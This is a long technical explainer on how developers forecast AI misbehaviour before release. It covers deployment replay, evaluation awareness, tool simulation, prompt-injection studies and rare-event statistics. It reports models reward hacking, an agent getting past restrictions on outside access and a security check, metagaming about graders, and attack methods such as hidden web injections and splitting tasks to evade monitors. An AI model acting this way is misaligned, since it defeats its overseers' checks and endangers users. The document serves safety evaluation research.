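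The team corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes, so it says the 0.047 result isn't confirmatory. Both corrections weakened the case for the team's own method, so there is little reason to suspect manipulation. But the first forecasts, the only ones registered before the team changed the pipeline, didn't clearly beat either alternative.

The improved simulation didn't make every estimate more accurate, either. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI forecast about 47 harassing responses per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5, which was further from the observed rate of 63.4.

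Other accounts of the work leave out much of this history. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the April amendment. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports the 92% and 54% figures but not the failure to beat the old rates.

### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users have changed what they ask. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to reality then splits into two factors:

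r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → X) / r(X)] × [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)].

The first factor on the right, the environment error, compares the simulated and real rates for the same model on the same kind of traffic, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation. The second, the prefix error, compares two simulations that differ only in whose conversations they use. If one factor is 2 and the other is 0.5, they cancel and the forecast is accurate by luck.

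For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, and tools are hard to simulate.

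The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that changes in what users ask can matter more. The simulation used GPT-5.1's conversations to forecast 37.8 responses with forbidden sexual content per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 88.7. When the team later simulated GPT-5.2 again as the baseline for its GPT-5.4 comparison, presumably with GPT-5.2's own conversations, the rate was 100.3. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 6.2, the real rate 24.9 and the later simulation 26.2. Unless the simulation changed between the two runs, most of the error in each forecast came from the prefixes.

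Traffic also changes while a model is in service. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing system prompts during these periods, so user behaviour doesn't explain all the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

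A developer can measure the environment error before releasing X by replaying Y's conversations with Y itself and comparing the result with Y's real rate. It can then compare r(X → Y) with r(Y → Y) instead of r(Y), which cancels any bias that affects both simulations equally, but doesn't help if the bias affects the models differently. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false alarms about fabricated facts, perhaps at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

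OpenAI used this comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In the system card, OpenAI reports median environment errors of 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. It forecast that the model would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for the number of categories, so if nothing had changed in any of 20 categories, about two would still count as significant.

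OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. As of the July card, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only model for which OpenAI had made forecasts without seeing the outcomes and then checked them.

### Finding faults that nobody had listed

The audit in the third step is meant to catch new kinds of fault, which a fixed list would miss. The one example so far is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and became that model's most common misaligned behaviour. The team later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release.

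OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, earning a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Someone writing test prompts would have had little reason to look for it. But finding one fairly common fault is weak evidence that the audit would find others, particularly when the team already knew what GPT-5.1 had done.

The team also audited GPT-5.4's real traffic and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. It then estimated how common a fault could be and still escape notice. It assumed that the audit would find any fault with at least ten examples among about 700,000 responses, and that there were at most ten new kinds of fault. It calculated the rate at which a fault would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which keeps the total chance of missing any of the ten below 5%.

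The answer is about 0.003%, or one response in 35,000. A fault that common would appear about 20 times on average in the sample, and chance would rarely bring the count below ten.

The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a fault that has ten examples. If detecting a fault took a hundred examples, the threshold would be several times higher. The audit also looked only for misaligned behaviour, not for new attack tactics. If someone used a new jailbreak to get forbidden content, the count in an existing category would rise, but the audit might not identify the jailbreak.

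For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation produced no calculator hacking and the audit found no new faults. The absence of calculator hacking is less reassuring because the method had badly underestimated it for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had since improved the simulation, but several of its environment errors for misaligned behaviour were still too large to be due to chance.

### Whether the model recognises a test

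A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave its conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each one came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

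The traditional tests included competition mathematics, programming tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic often involved homework or people casually trying out the model.

A model that can spot a test may not think about tests while it works, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. In real traffic, the model explicitly considered whether someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of cases, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in the alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real cases and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. The replay's rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

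This is strong evidence that real conversations look more natural to a model than artificial tests do. But the comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem. The study therefore shows that low evaluation awareness is an advantage over artificial tests, but not over hard-case sets.

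GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own deployment, so it had written the earlier replies in each conversation. A candidate model has to continue another model's conversations, which could reveal that it is being tested. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in real use. These figures don't count cases where the model recognised a test without writing it down.

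Real traffic can also look artificial. In a forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, one commenter said that models start reasoning about tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. The commenter suggested that this is why awareness was slightly lower in the replay than in real use. A replay with fewer tool errors would also leave out situations where models may misbehave.

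Newer models make both kinds of test harder to interpret. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, said much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research considered its tests of Astra less informative as a result. Replayed conversations should be harder for Astra to recognise than artificial tests. However, detecting some kinds of misaligned behaviour relies on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information.

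### Old attacks on a new model

The replay measures how often the model's responses contain a fault. For forbidden content, that rate combines how often people ask for it with how often the model provides it. Suppose that attempts of kind a appear in a share m(a) of all messages, and that model X gives in to them with probability s(a). Then

r(X) = Σ m(a)s(a).

The replay uses s(a) from the new model, X, and m(a) from the traffic of the old model, Y, so it forecasts how often X would produce harmful content if people attacked it exactly as they had attacked Y.

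Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 messages to the old model ask for help with a violent crime, and that it helps in 20 cases. In the replay, the new model helps in 10, so the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, a jailbreak becomes popular and these requests triple to 150 per 100,000 messages. If the new model still helps with a fifth of them, the real rate is 30 per 100,000. That is 50% higher than the old model's rate, even though the developer correctly measured that the new model was half as likely to help with the original requests.

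The forecasts for GPT-5.2 may contain a real case of this. The simulation predicted that forbidden sexual content would become less common than with GPT-5.1, but it became 1.7 times as common. Of the 13 large changes, this was the only one whose direction the simulation got wrong. If users had started asking for such content more often, replaying older conversations couldn't have shown the increase.

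Replaying the same prefixes to two models is useful for comparing them, because a difference in their rates can't come from a change in users. For violent wrongdoing, the simulated rate was 26.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 15.9 for GPT-5.4. If both simulations used GPT-5.2's conversations, as the method implies, GPT-5.4 was less likely to help with the same requests. The real rates fell by a similar amount, but that drop could also have come from users asking less often.

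Even in a direct comparison, the prefixes contain few successful deliberate attacks and many conversations that go wrong by accident. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* describes OpenAI's results for that model as "fully mundane alignment concerns on ordinary prompts", mostly about deceiving the user. The method is designed to sample ordinary conversations, so a low rate of forbidden content may just mean that few people in the sample tried to get it.

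The forecasts also leave out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the company expects users to see fewer violations than forecast. These safeguards probably stop some kinds of attack more often than others, so the model's own violation rate could fall by more or less than the rate users experience.

Replaying old conversations may also make the new model look safer than it is. People who attack the old model repeat what works and drop what doesn't, so its traffic contains many attacks suited to its weaknesses. The replay tests the new model against those attacks, but not against the ones people will develop after they have had time to study the new model.

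## Simulating tools, files and past incidents for AI agents

A developer can replay a chat from its text alone, but an agent's work also depends on files, online services and the effects of its own earlier actions. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. In the log, the old model opened one file, changed a line and ran the test again. The new model opens a different file, whose contents aren't in the log. Once it makes a different change, the logged test results no longer apply either.

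Errors also accumulate, because a single agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, as Williams and colleagues point out. If each invented result had an independent 1% chance of containing a noticeable mistake, a session with 200 results would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one.

Giving the new model real tools would make the test realistic, but an untested model could delete somebody's work or leak private data during the test, causing the harm the developer was trying to forecast.

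### OpenAI's tool simulator

A tool simulator is a second language model that writes what a tool would have returned. The candidate model issues a command, the simulator supplies a result, and the candidate carries on without touching a live system. With only the conversation to work from, the simulator has to guess the contents of files it has never seen. Williams and colleagues therefore gave it four aids:

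- **The original trajectory**, which is the record of what the old model did and what its tools returned. If the new model repeats a command, the simulator can repeat the recorded result. The record also preserves outages and other failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. This aid helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- **The code at the right commit**, meaning the saved version of the project that the programmer was using, plus any files not yet added to the project's history. The simulator can run commands on this copy in an isolated container and return the real output, as long as they don't need a network.
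- **A database of past tool calls and results** from other conversations, which shows the simulator what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only network services**, which let the simulator look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

The team tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, sampled uniformly from those for which it had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

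To measure realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would pick the simulated version 50% of the time. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

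The judge could spot a crude simulation, since it identified the real version 88.4% of the time when the simulator had no aids. But it was the same model as the simulator and may have shared its blind spots. The team also used AI agents to revise the instructions for both over eight rounds, alternating between raising the simulator's score and strengthening the judge. The simulator was therefore tuned to fool this particular judge, and a different model, or a programmer who knew the code, might still notice something wrong.

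A convincing simulation can also produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a real service fails on one call in 50, the simulated one fails on one in 500, and the model misbehaves after one in ten failures. The model would then misbehave 200 times per 100,000 calls in real use but only 20 times in the simulation, even though each simulated session looks realistic.

Comparing rates is therefore a more useful check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 reran its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were only just within the error bars of the rates in the original sessions. The simulation then indicated that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour inside the company, so the check covers only a model rerunning its own sessions.

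The choice of users also limits the result. OpenAI's employees have little reason to attack their own company's agent, so their sessions mostly show what goes wrong during honest work. OpenAI also had its employees' code, but to do the same for an outside customer, it would need a copy of that customer's private project as it stood at the time of the session.

### Simulations with less information

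*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) suggests how much harder the task is without those records. Each of its simulated coding sessions began with the first user message from one of 50 real transcripts, and a judge compared the result with the original session. Having a model critique and refine the simulation made it more realistic for all four models tested, but a significant gap between the simulated and real sessions remained.

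The same experiments exposed a problem with using win rates to measure realism. Some preferences were circular, as if a judge preferred simulation A to B, B to C, and C to A. A win rate near 50% is evidence that one judge couldn't tell two sets of sessions apart, but testers can't use win rates to compare how far simulations are from reality across studies.

Some developers accept a less complete simulation. When Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service agents, it fakes the responses of any tool that would change something, such as an account. Tools that only read information, such as a search of help articles, can stay live. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated sessions took less than ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before they reached customers.

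Nubank's method does not test delays, lasting changes to data or the behaviour of the bank's underlying systems. For example, an agent might send the same payment twice because the first confirmation arrived late. The simulation would miss this fault because it invents a confirmation instantly. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping it consistent with the live tools.

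### Tests made from an agent's own failures

Developers can also start from sessions in which an agent did something wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this process for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave employees limited, monitored access to the model, but paused that access after the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught.

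In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to report the results only inside the company, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it.

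The first incident suggests that a useful test needs conflicting instructions, a barrier and enough time for the agent to get past it. A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no breach. In the second incident, the individual steps could look acceptable even though the sequence was not, so the grader has to judge the whole session.

OpenAI built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen and says that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It doesn't give the number of tests or any scores. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. Because OpenAI made several changes, outsiders can't tell how much the new tests contributed.

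To check the monitoring system, OpenAI reran a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every action they missed was of low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but by luck the command timed out. The low-severity rating may still be fair if the machine was disposable.

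OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its original misbehaviour, because its output is partly random and the rebuilt environments are imperfect. A rerun without an incident could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model didn't attempt anything forbidden. Testers can distinguish these cases by counting only the runs in which it made an attempt. But if it did so in eight of 20 runs and the safeguards caught all eight attempts, their true miss rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

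OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. That is encouraging, but it's hard to say how strong this evidence is without the number of users or sessions.

### Prompt injections are missing from user messages

To find prompt injections, a developer needs a record of what the agent read, including emails, attachments and tool results, as well as what users typed. If an honest user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains an injection, the user's message will show no sign of it. Even this record covers only the material the agent opened.

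Researchers can instead look for injections where attackers leave them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases associated with injections. It added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. Of 31,206 matches, reviewers confirmed 15,387 as instructions aimed at AI systems. Many of the others came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

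In Common Crawl itself, the team found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight pages per million. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed cases in the full collection, and 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. The largest category, with 8,894 cases, was attempts to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and 13 to steal information.

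These counts miss injections with unusual wording. The team also found that 99% of cases contained a direct instruction to the model to abandon its task, but many of the team's search phrases were themselves such instructions, so an attack that looked like an ordinary note in a document would be much less likely to match.

Google also searched Common Crawl for common phrases, then used its Gemini model and finally human reviewers to remove false alarms. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, advice to AI systems and efforts to keep them away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

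Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and it can't include private email or company documents. Someone who wants one company's data has good reason to email its staff instead of publishing the attack on the open web. The 13 cases of attempted theft are therefore weak evidence about what an agent with access to an inbox will encounter.

Benchmarks can contain a very different mix of attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests software for detecting injections, includes 1,181 cases from production websites that try to extract a model's system prompt. Khodayari and colleagues found nine such attempts in their whole collection. Another *BrowseSafe++* category, with 1,071 production cases, shares its name with the academic benchmark InjecAgent. Researchers therefore probably placed at least some of the attacks in real pages themselves, and the counts don't show how often each attack occurs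 on the web.

### Injections written by competitors

Competitions supply the targeted attacks that web searches rarely find. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), entrants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send a message. They made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 unique prompts. Some were failed attacks and some may not have been attacks, so the organisers had a model label them. In one batch, it labelled 104,583 as injections, 9,452 as harmless and 23,911 as unclear. A test that keeps only successful attacks doesn't need these labels, but it loses the failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

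*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took 4,700 successful attacks from another competition. The attacks cover 44 settings in which companies might use agents, and the paper kept up to five for each combination of model and harmful behaviour. Most of the agents it tested broke a rule in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers keep the attacks private and plan to add new ones from later competitions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

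In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how to rebuild an agent's surroundings. They ran a competition with 41 scenarios, each with an innocent user request, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action to provoke. Coding scenarios used copies of open-source projects and conversation histories derived from real coding sessions. In the 18 scenarios with other text-based tools, the tools' results were either written in advance or generated by a model. For agents that operate a screen, the team built simple websites and put the attacks in places such as adverts and sidebars.

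To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a model checked whether its final reply concealed this. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

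Those rates were measured under conditions that differ from real attacks. Entrants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew which action they had to provoke, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But they had only one turn to succeed, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. A few skilled entrants also contributed a large share of the successes, so the mix of attacks partly reflects their habits.

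New rounds keep the attacks up to date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan had run the competition six times by August 2026. It has since organised a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Testing the actual harness avoids the mistakes that can occur when rebuilding it, but the attackers are still people competing for a prize.

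### What the agent sees

A realistic attack can give misleading results if the test presents it in an unrealistic form. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from the web and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
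|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Model failures on very long pages explain some of the difference but not most of it, since leaving out the failed HTML runs raises the rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. A tester who converts every page to plain text could therefore make an agent that reads HTML look nearly three times as vulnerable as it is.

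The experiment also gave the models nothing to do except write a summary. An agent with access to email could do more damage by following the same instruction, but the product it runs in might ask the user to approve an email before sending it. Testing the model alone can't show how often such a safeguard works.

Google tests its Workspace products more directly. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks from the company's own testers, automated attack tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and remove duplicates, and a model then generates variants. Google runs these against products such as Gmail and Docs, using a standard set of files, with and without a new defence.

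This comparison isolates the effect of the defence, but Google doesn't publish the success rates. Google also divides the generated variants between training and testing, so the test may contain attacks very similar to those used in training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that generates attacks on the company's browser agent. Reinforcement learning trains this attacker by rewarding successful attacks. Such an attacker can find weaknesses before criminals do, but it learns what works against the agent, which may differ from what criminals try.

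## Estimating attacks too rare to appear in a sample

Competitions and automated attackers can show that an attack works, but not how often real users try it. To estimate that, a developer has to sample its traffic, and the most serious attacks may be too rare to appear in the sample. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. But if each ChatGPT user had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 70 times a week.

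### What a sample with no events proves

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and a developer checks N conversations picked at random. The chance that none of them contains the fault is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A developer who finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic for their replay of 100,000 WildChat conversations, where a fault with a rate of 3 per 100,000 had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

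An upper bound is much less informative than an estimate. If a sample of a million conversations contains no instance of a fault, the true rate could still be one in 400,000 or one in 10 billion. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 instances, which means checking a billion conversations for a fault that occurs once in 10 million. The Decoder mentions risks of about this rarity among those that are hard to catch with OpenAI's replay method.

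The 3/N rule also requires independent observations. If 100,000 sampled messages came from 20,000 people, and each person either always or never triggers the fault, the sample contains only about 20,000 independent observations. The upper bound then rises from 3 to 15 per 100,000.

The rule also works only if one event is enough for the developer to notice the fault. In its audit of GPT-5.4, OpenAI assumed it would take ten, which is the main reason the audit's detection threshold was one in 35,000 responses instead of the one in 230,000 the rule would give.

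### Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

A developer can learn more from the same number of checks by dividing its traffic into parts and sampling the suspicious part more heavily. This is called stratified sampling. If part h makes up a share W(h) of the traffic, and reviewers find k(h) cases among n(h) sampled conversations, the estimated overall rate is

Σ W(h) × k(h)/n(h),

and the variance of that estimate is

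Σ W(h)² × p(h)(1 − p(h))/n(h),

where p(h) is the true rate in part h.

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations, and 2% of flagged conversations are misuse, compared with 0.001% of the rest. The overall misuse rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.001%, or about 21 per 100,000 conversations.

The developer samples 5,000 conversations from each part. The flagged sample should contain about 100 cases, which puts that part's contribution at 20 per 100,000, give or take 4. The unflagged sample should contain 0.05 cases, so it will probably contain none. If so, the upper bound on the rate in unflagged traffic is 3/5,000. Unflagged traffic could then be adding as many as 59 cases per 100,000 to the total, so the developer can't rule out that it contains most of the misuse.

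This is easy to overlook because a developer who puts the observed rates into the variance formula gets a variance of zero for 99% of its traffic. The developer then reports a total of 20, give or take 4, when the total could be nearly 80.

Moving checks from the flagged part to the unflagged part improves the estimate only slowly. The estimate's variance is lowest when each part's share of the checks is proportional to W(h)√(p(h)(1 − p(h))). Of 10,000 checks, that gives about 3,100 to the flagged part and 6,900 to the unflagged part, but those 6,900 unflagged conversations would still probably contain no cases. Lowering the upper bound on the unflagged rate to 5 per 100,000 would require checking about 60,000 unflagged conversations and finding no cases.

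Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual conversations. The developer gives each conversation i in a log of N its own probability of selection, π(i), which can rise with the classifier's score. The estimated rate is

(1/N) Σ y(i)/π(i),

where the sum runs over the selected conversations and y(i) is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise. In a log of 10 million conversations divided as before, the developer selects one in 20 of the flagged conversations, so each case found there counts as 20. It selects one in 1,980 of the others, so a single unflagged case counts as 1,980 and roughly doubles the estimate, from 20 to 40 per 100,000.

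The estimate is right on average only if every case of misuse had some chance of being selected. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, π(i) is zero for all the others, and weighting cannot account for any misuse in them.

### LASER and the value of a good signal

The savings depend on how much more common the cases are where the signal appears. OpenAI's worsening-mood signal is weak. If a tenth of conversations showed it and contained breaches at twice the rate of the rest, sampling them more heavily would reduce the number of checks needed for a given precision by only about 1%. In the previous example, the best allocation would reduce that number by about 90%, because misuse was 2,000 times as common in the flagged part.

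OpenAI's tool for picking out high-value conversations, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), is an attempt to build a better signal. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns a list of numbers, such as an embedding, into a probability. It takes little enough computation to run on millions of conversations, while a reasoning model can judge difficult cases but takes far more. The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the reasoning model's judgments improve the classifier, which then picks the next batch.

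A tool like this makes failures easier to find. To estimate their rate, the developer also has to record how likely each conversation was to enter the sample, and keep sampling some conversations with low scores. An attacker can evade the search by writing messages that look ordinary. The spies who used Claude Code did something similar when they split their operation into routine-looking tasks. The developer could find attacks disguised this way only in the low-scoring part of the sample, where each case found carries the most weight and the estimate is least stable.

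### When false alarms outnumber attacks

These calculations assumed a perfect grader. If the grader also labelled 0.1% of harmless conversations as misuse, it would report about five false cases among the 5,000 unflagged conversations. Each would add about 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. Together they would raise it by about 99 per 100,000, when the true overall rate is 21 per 100,000.

The problem is just as bad in a simple random sample. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 conversations contain a successful attack, and that the grader catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). The grader would flag 9 real cases and about 100 false ones, or about 109 in all.

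A developer who knows both error rates can correct the figure by reversing Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the measured rate. If p is the true rate, m the measured rate, d the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then m = dp + f(1 − p), so

p = (m − f)/(d − f).

With the numbers above, that is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or about 10 per 100,000. But the correction subtracts two numbers that are almost equal, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate changes the result a lot. The table shows the corrected estimate for different assumed false-positive rates when the grader reports 109 per 100,000.

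| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 32 |
| 0.09% | 21 |
| 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.11% | −1 |

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the grader really caught only 80% of attacks, the corrected estimate would be 11 instead of 10.

To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.005 percentage points, the developer would need about 1.5 million conversations that people had confirmed as harmless. Even then, the corrected estimate could be off by more than 5 per 100,000, which is half the true rate. The false-positive rate may also change with the product, the language or the model that wrote the responses.

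Comparing two models is easier. If the grader has the same error rates for both, the false positives cancel, so the false-positive rate hardly affects the comparison. The difference between the measured rates is (d − f) times the difference between the true rates, where d is the grader's detection rate and f is its false-positive rate.

It usually takes less work to have people read the conversations the grader flagged. They would read 109 conversations, confirm 9 and divide by the sensitivity to get an estimate of 10. This removes the need to know the false-positive rate, but it means strangers read 100 innocent conversations. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity, which testers measure on attacks they already know about. If an attacker finds a way to get harmful answers that the grader labels harmless, reviewers never see those cases, and the estimate is too low with no sign of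 a problem.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

A successful attack can be rare because few people write the prompt or because the model seldom complies with it. The second case is easy to miss because a log contains only one response to most prompts, so a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries will nearly always look like a failed attack.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The team sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3%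 to 17.9%.

The models are weaker than those large developers now deploy, and an automated judge decided what counted as harmful. A judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would make about 63% of requests look vulnerable after 10,000 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Some of the increase could therefore come from false alarms, although the low figure for Olmo suggests the judge didn't make such errors at that rate for every model.

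Researchers began with a much simpler version of the problem, estimating how often a model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular rare token. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal activity, and importance sampling did better. A harmful answer is harder to study because it can run to hundreds of tokens and take many forms.

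### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. Such a test would have no successes to count, so Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's probability of drawing the harmful response, which they call its elicitation probability.

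They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b,

where a and b are constants. The team takes the ten highest scores in the test, fits a straight line to them and extends it to a larger n.

A simplified example with two points shows how the method works. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% of at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, it shrinks to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000 would work about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test worked more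 than about once in 10,000 tries.

The result depends heavily on a few prompts. If the top 0.1% had started at 10^−5 instead, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to about 0.03%. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

For their main experiment, the researchers had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of those models. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how risky the riskiest question would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have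 been very far off.

For comparison, the team fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This simpler method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. The methods differed more in predicting what share of questions would exceed a given risk, where the new method was wrong by an average factor of 6 to 7 and the bell curve by at least 2,000. The bell curve was less accurate because most of the scores come from ordinary questions, which provide little information about the extreme ones.

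Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a model can calculate that in a single pass. The same information worded differently didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled full responses and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The forecasts for the riskiest question were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. A keyword is still only a rough sign that an answer would help an attacker.

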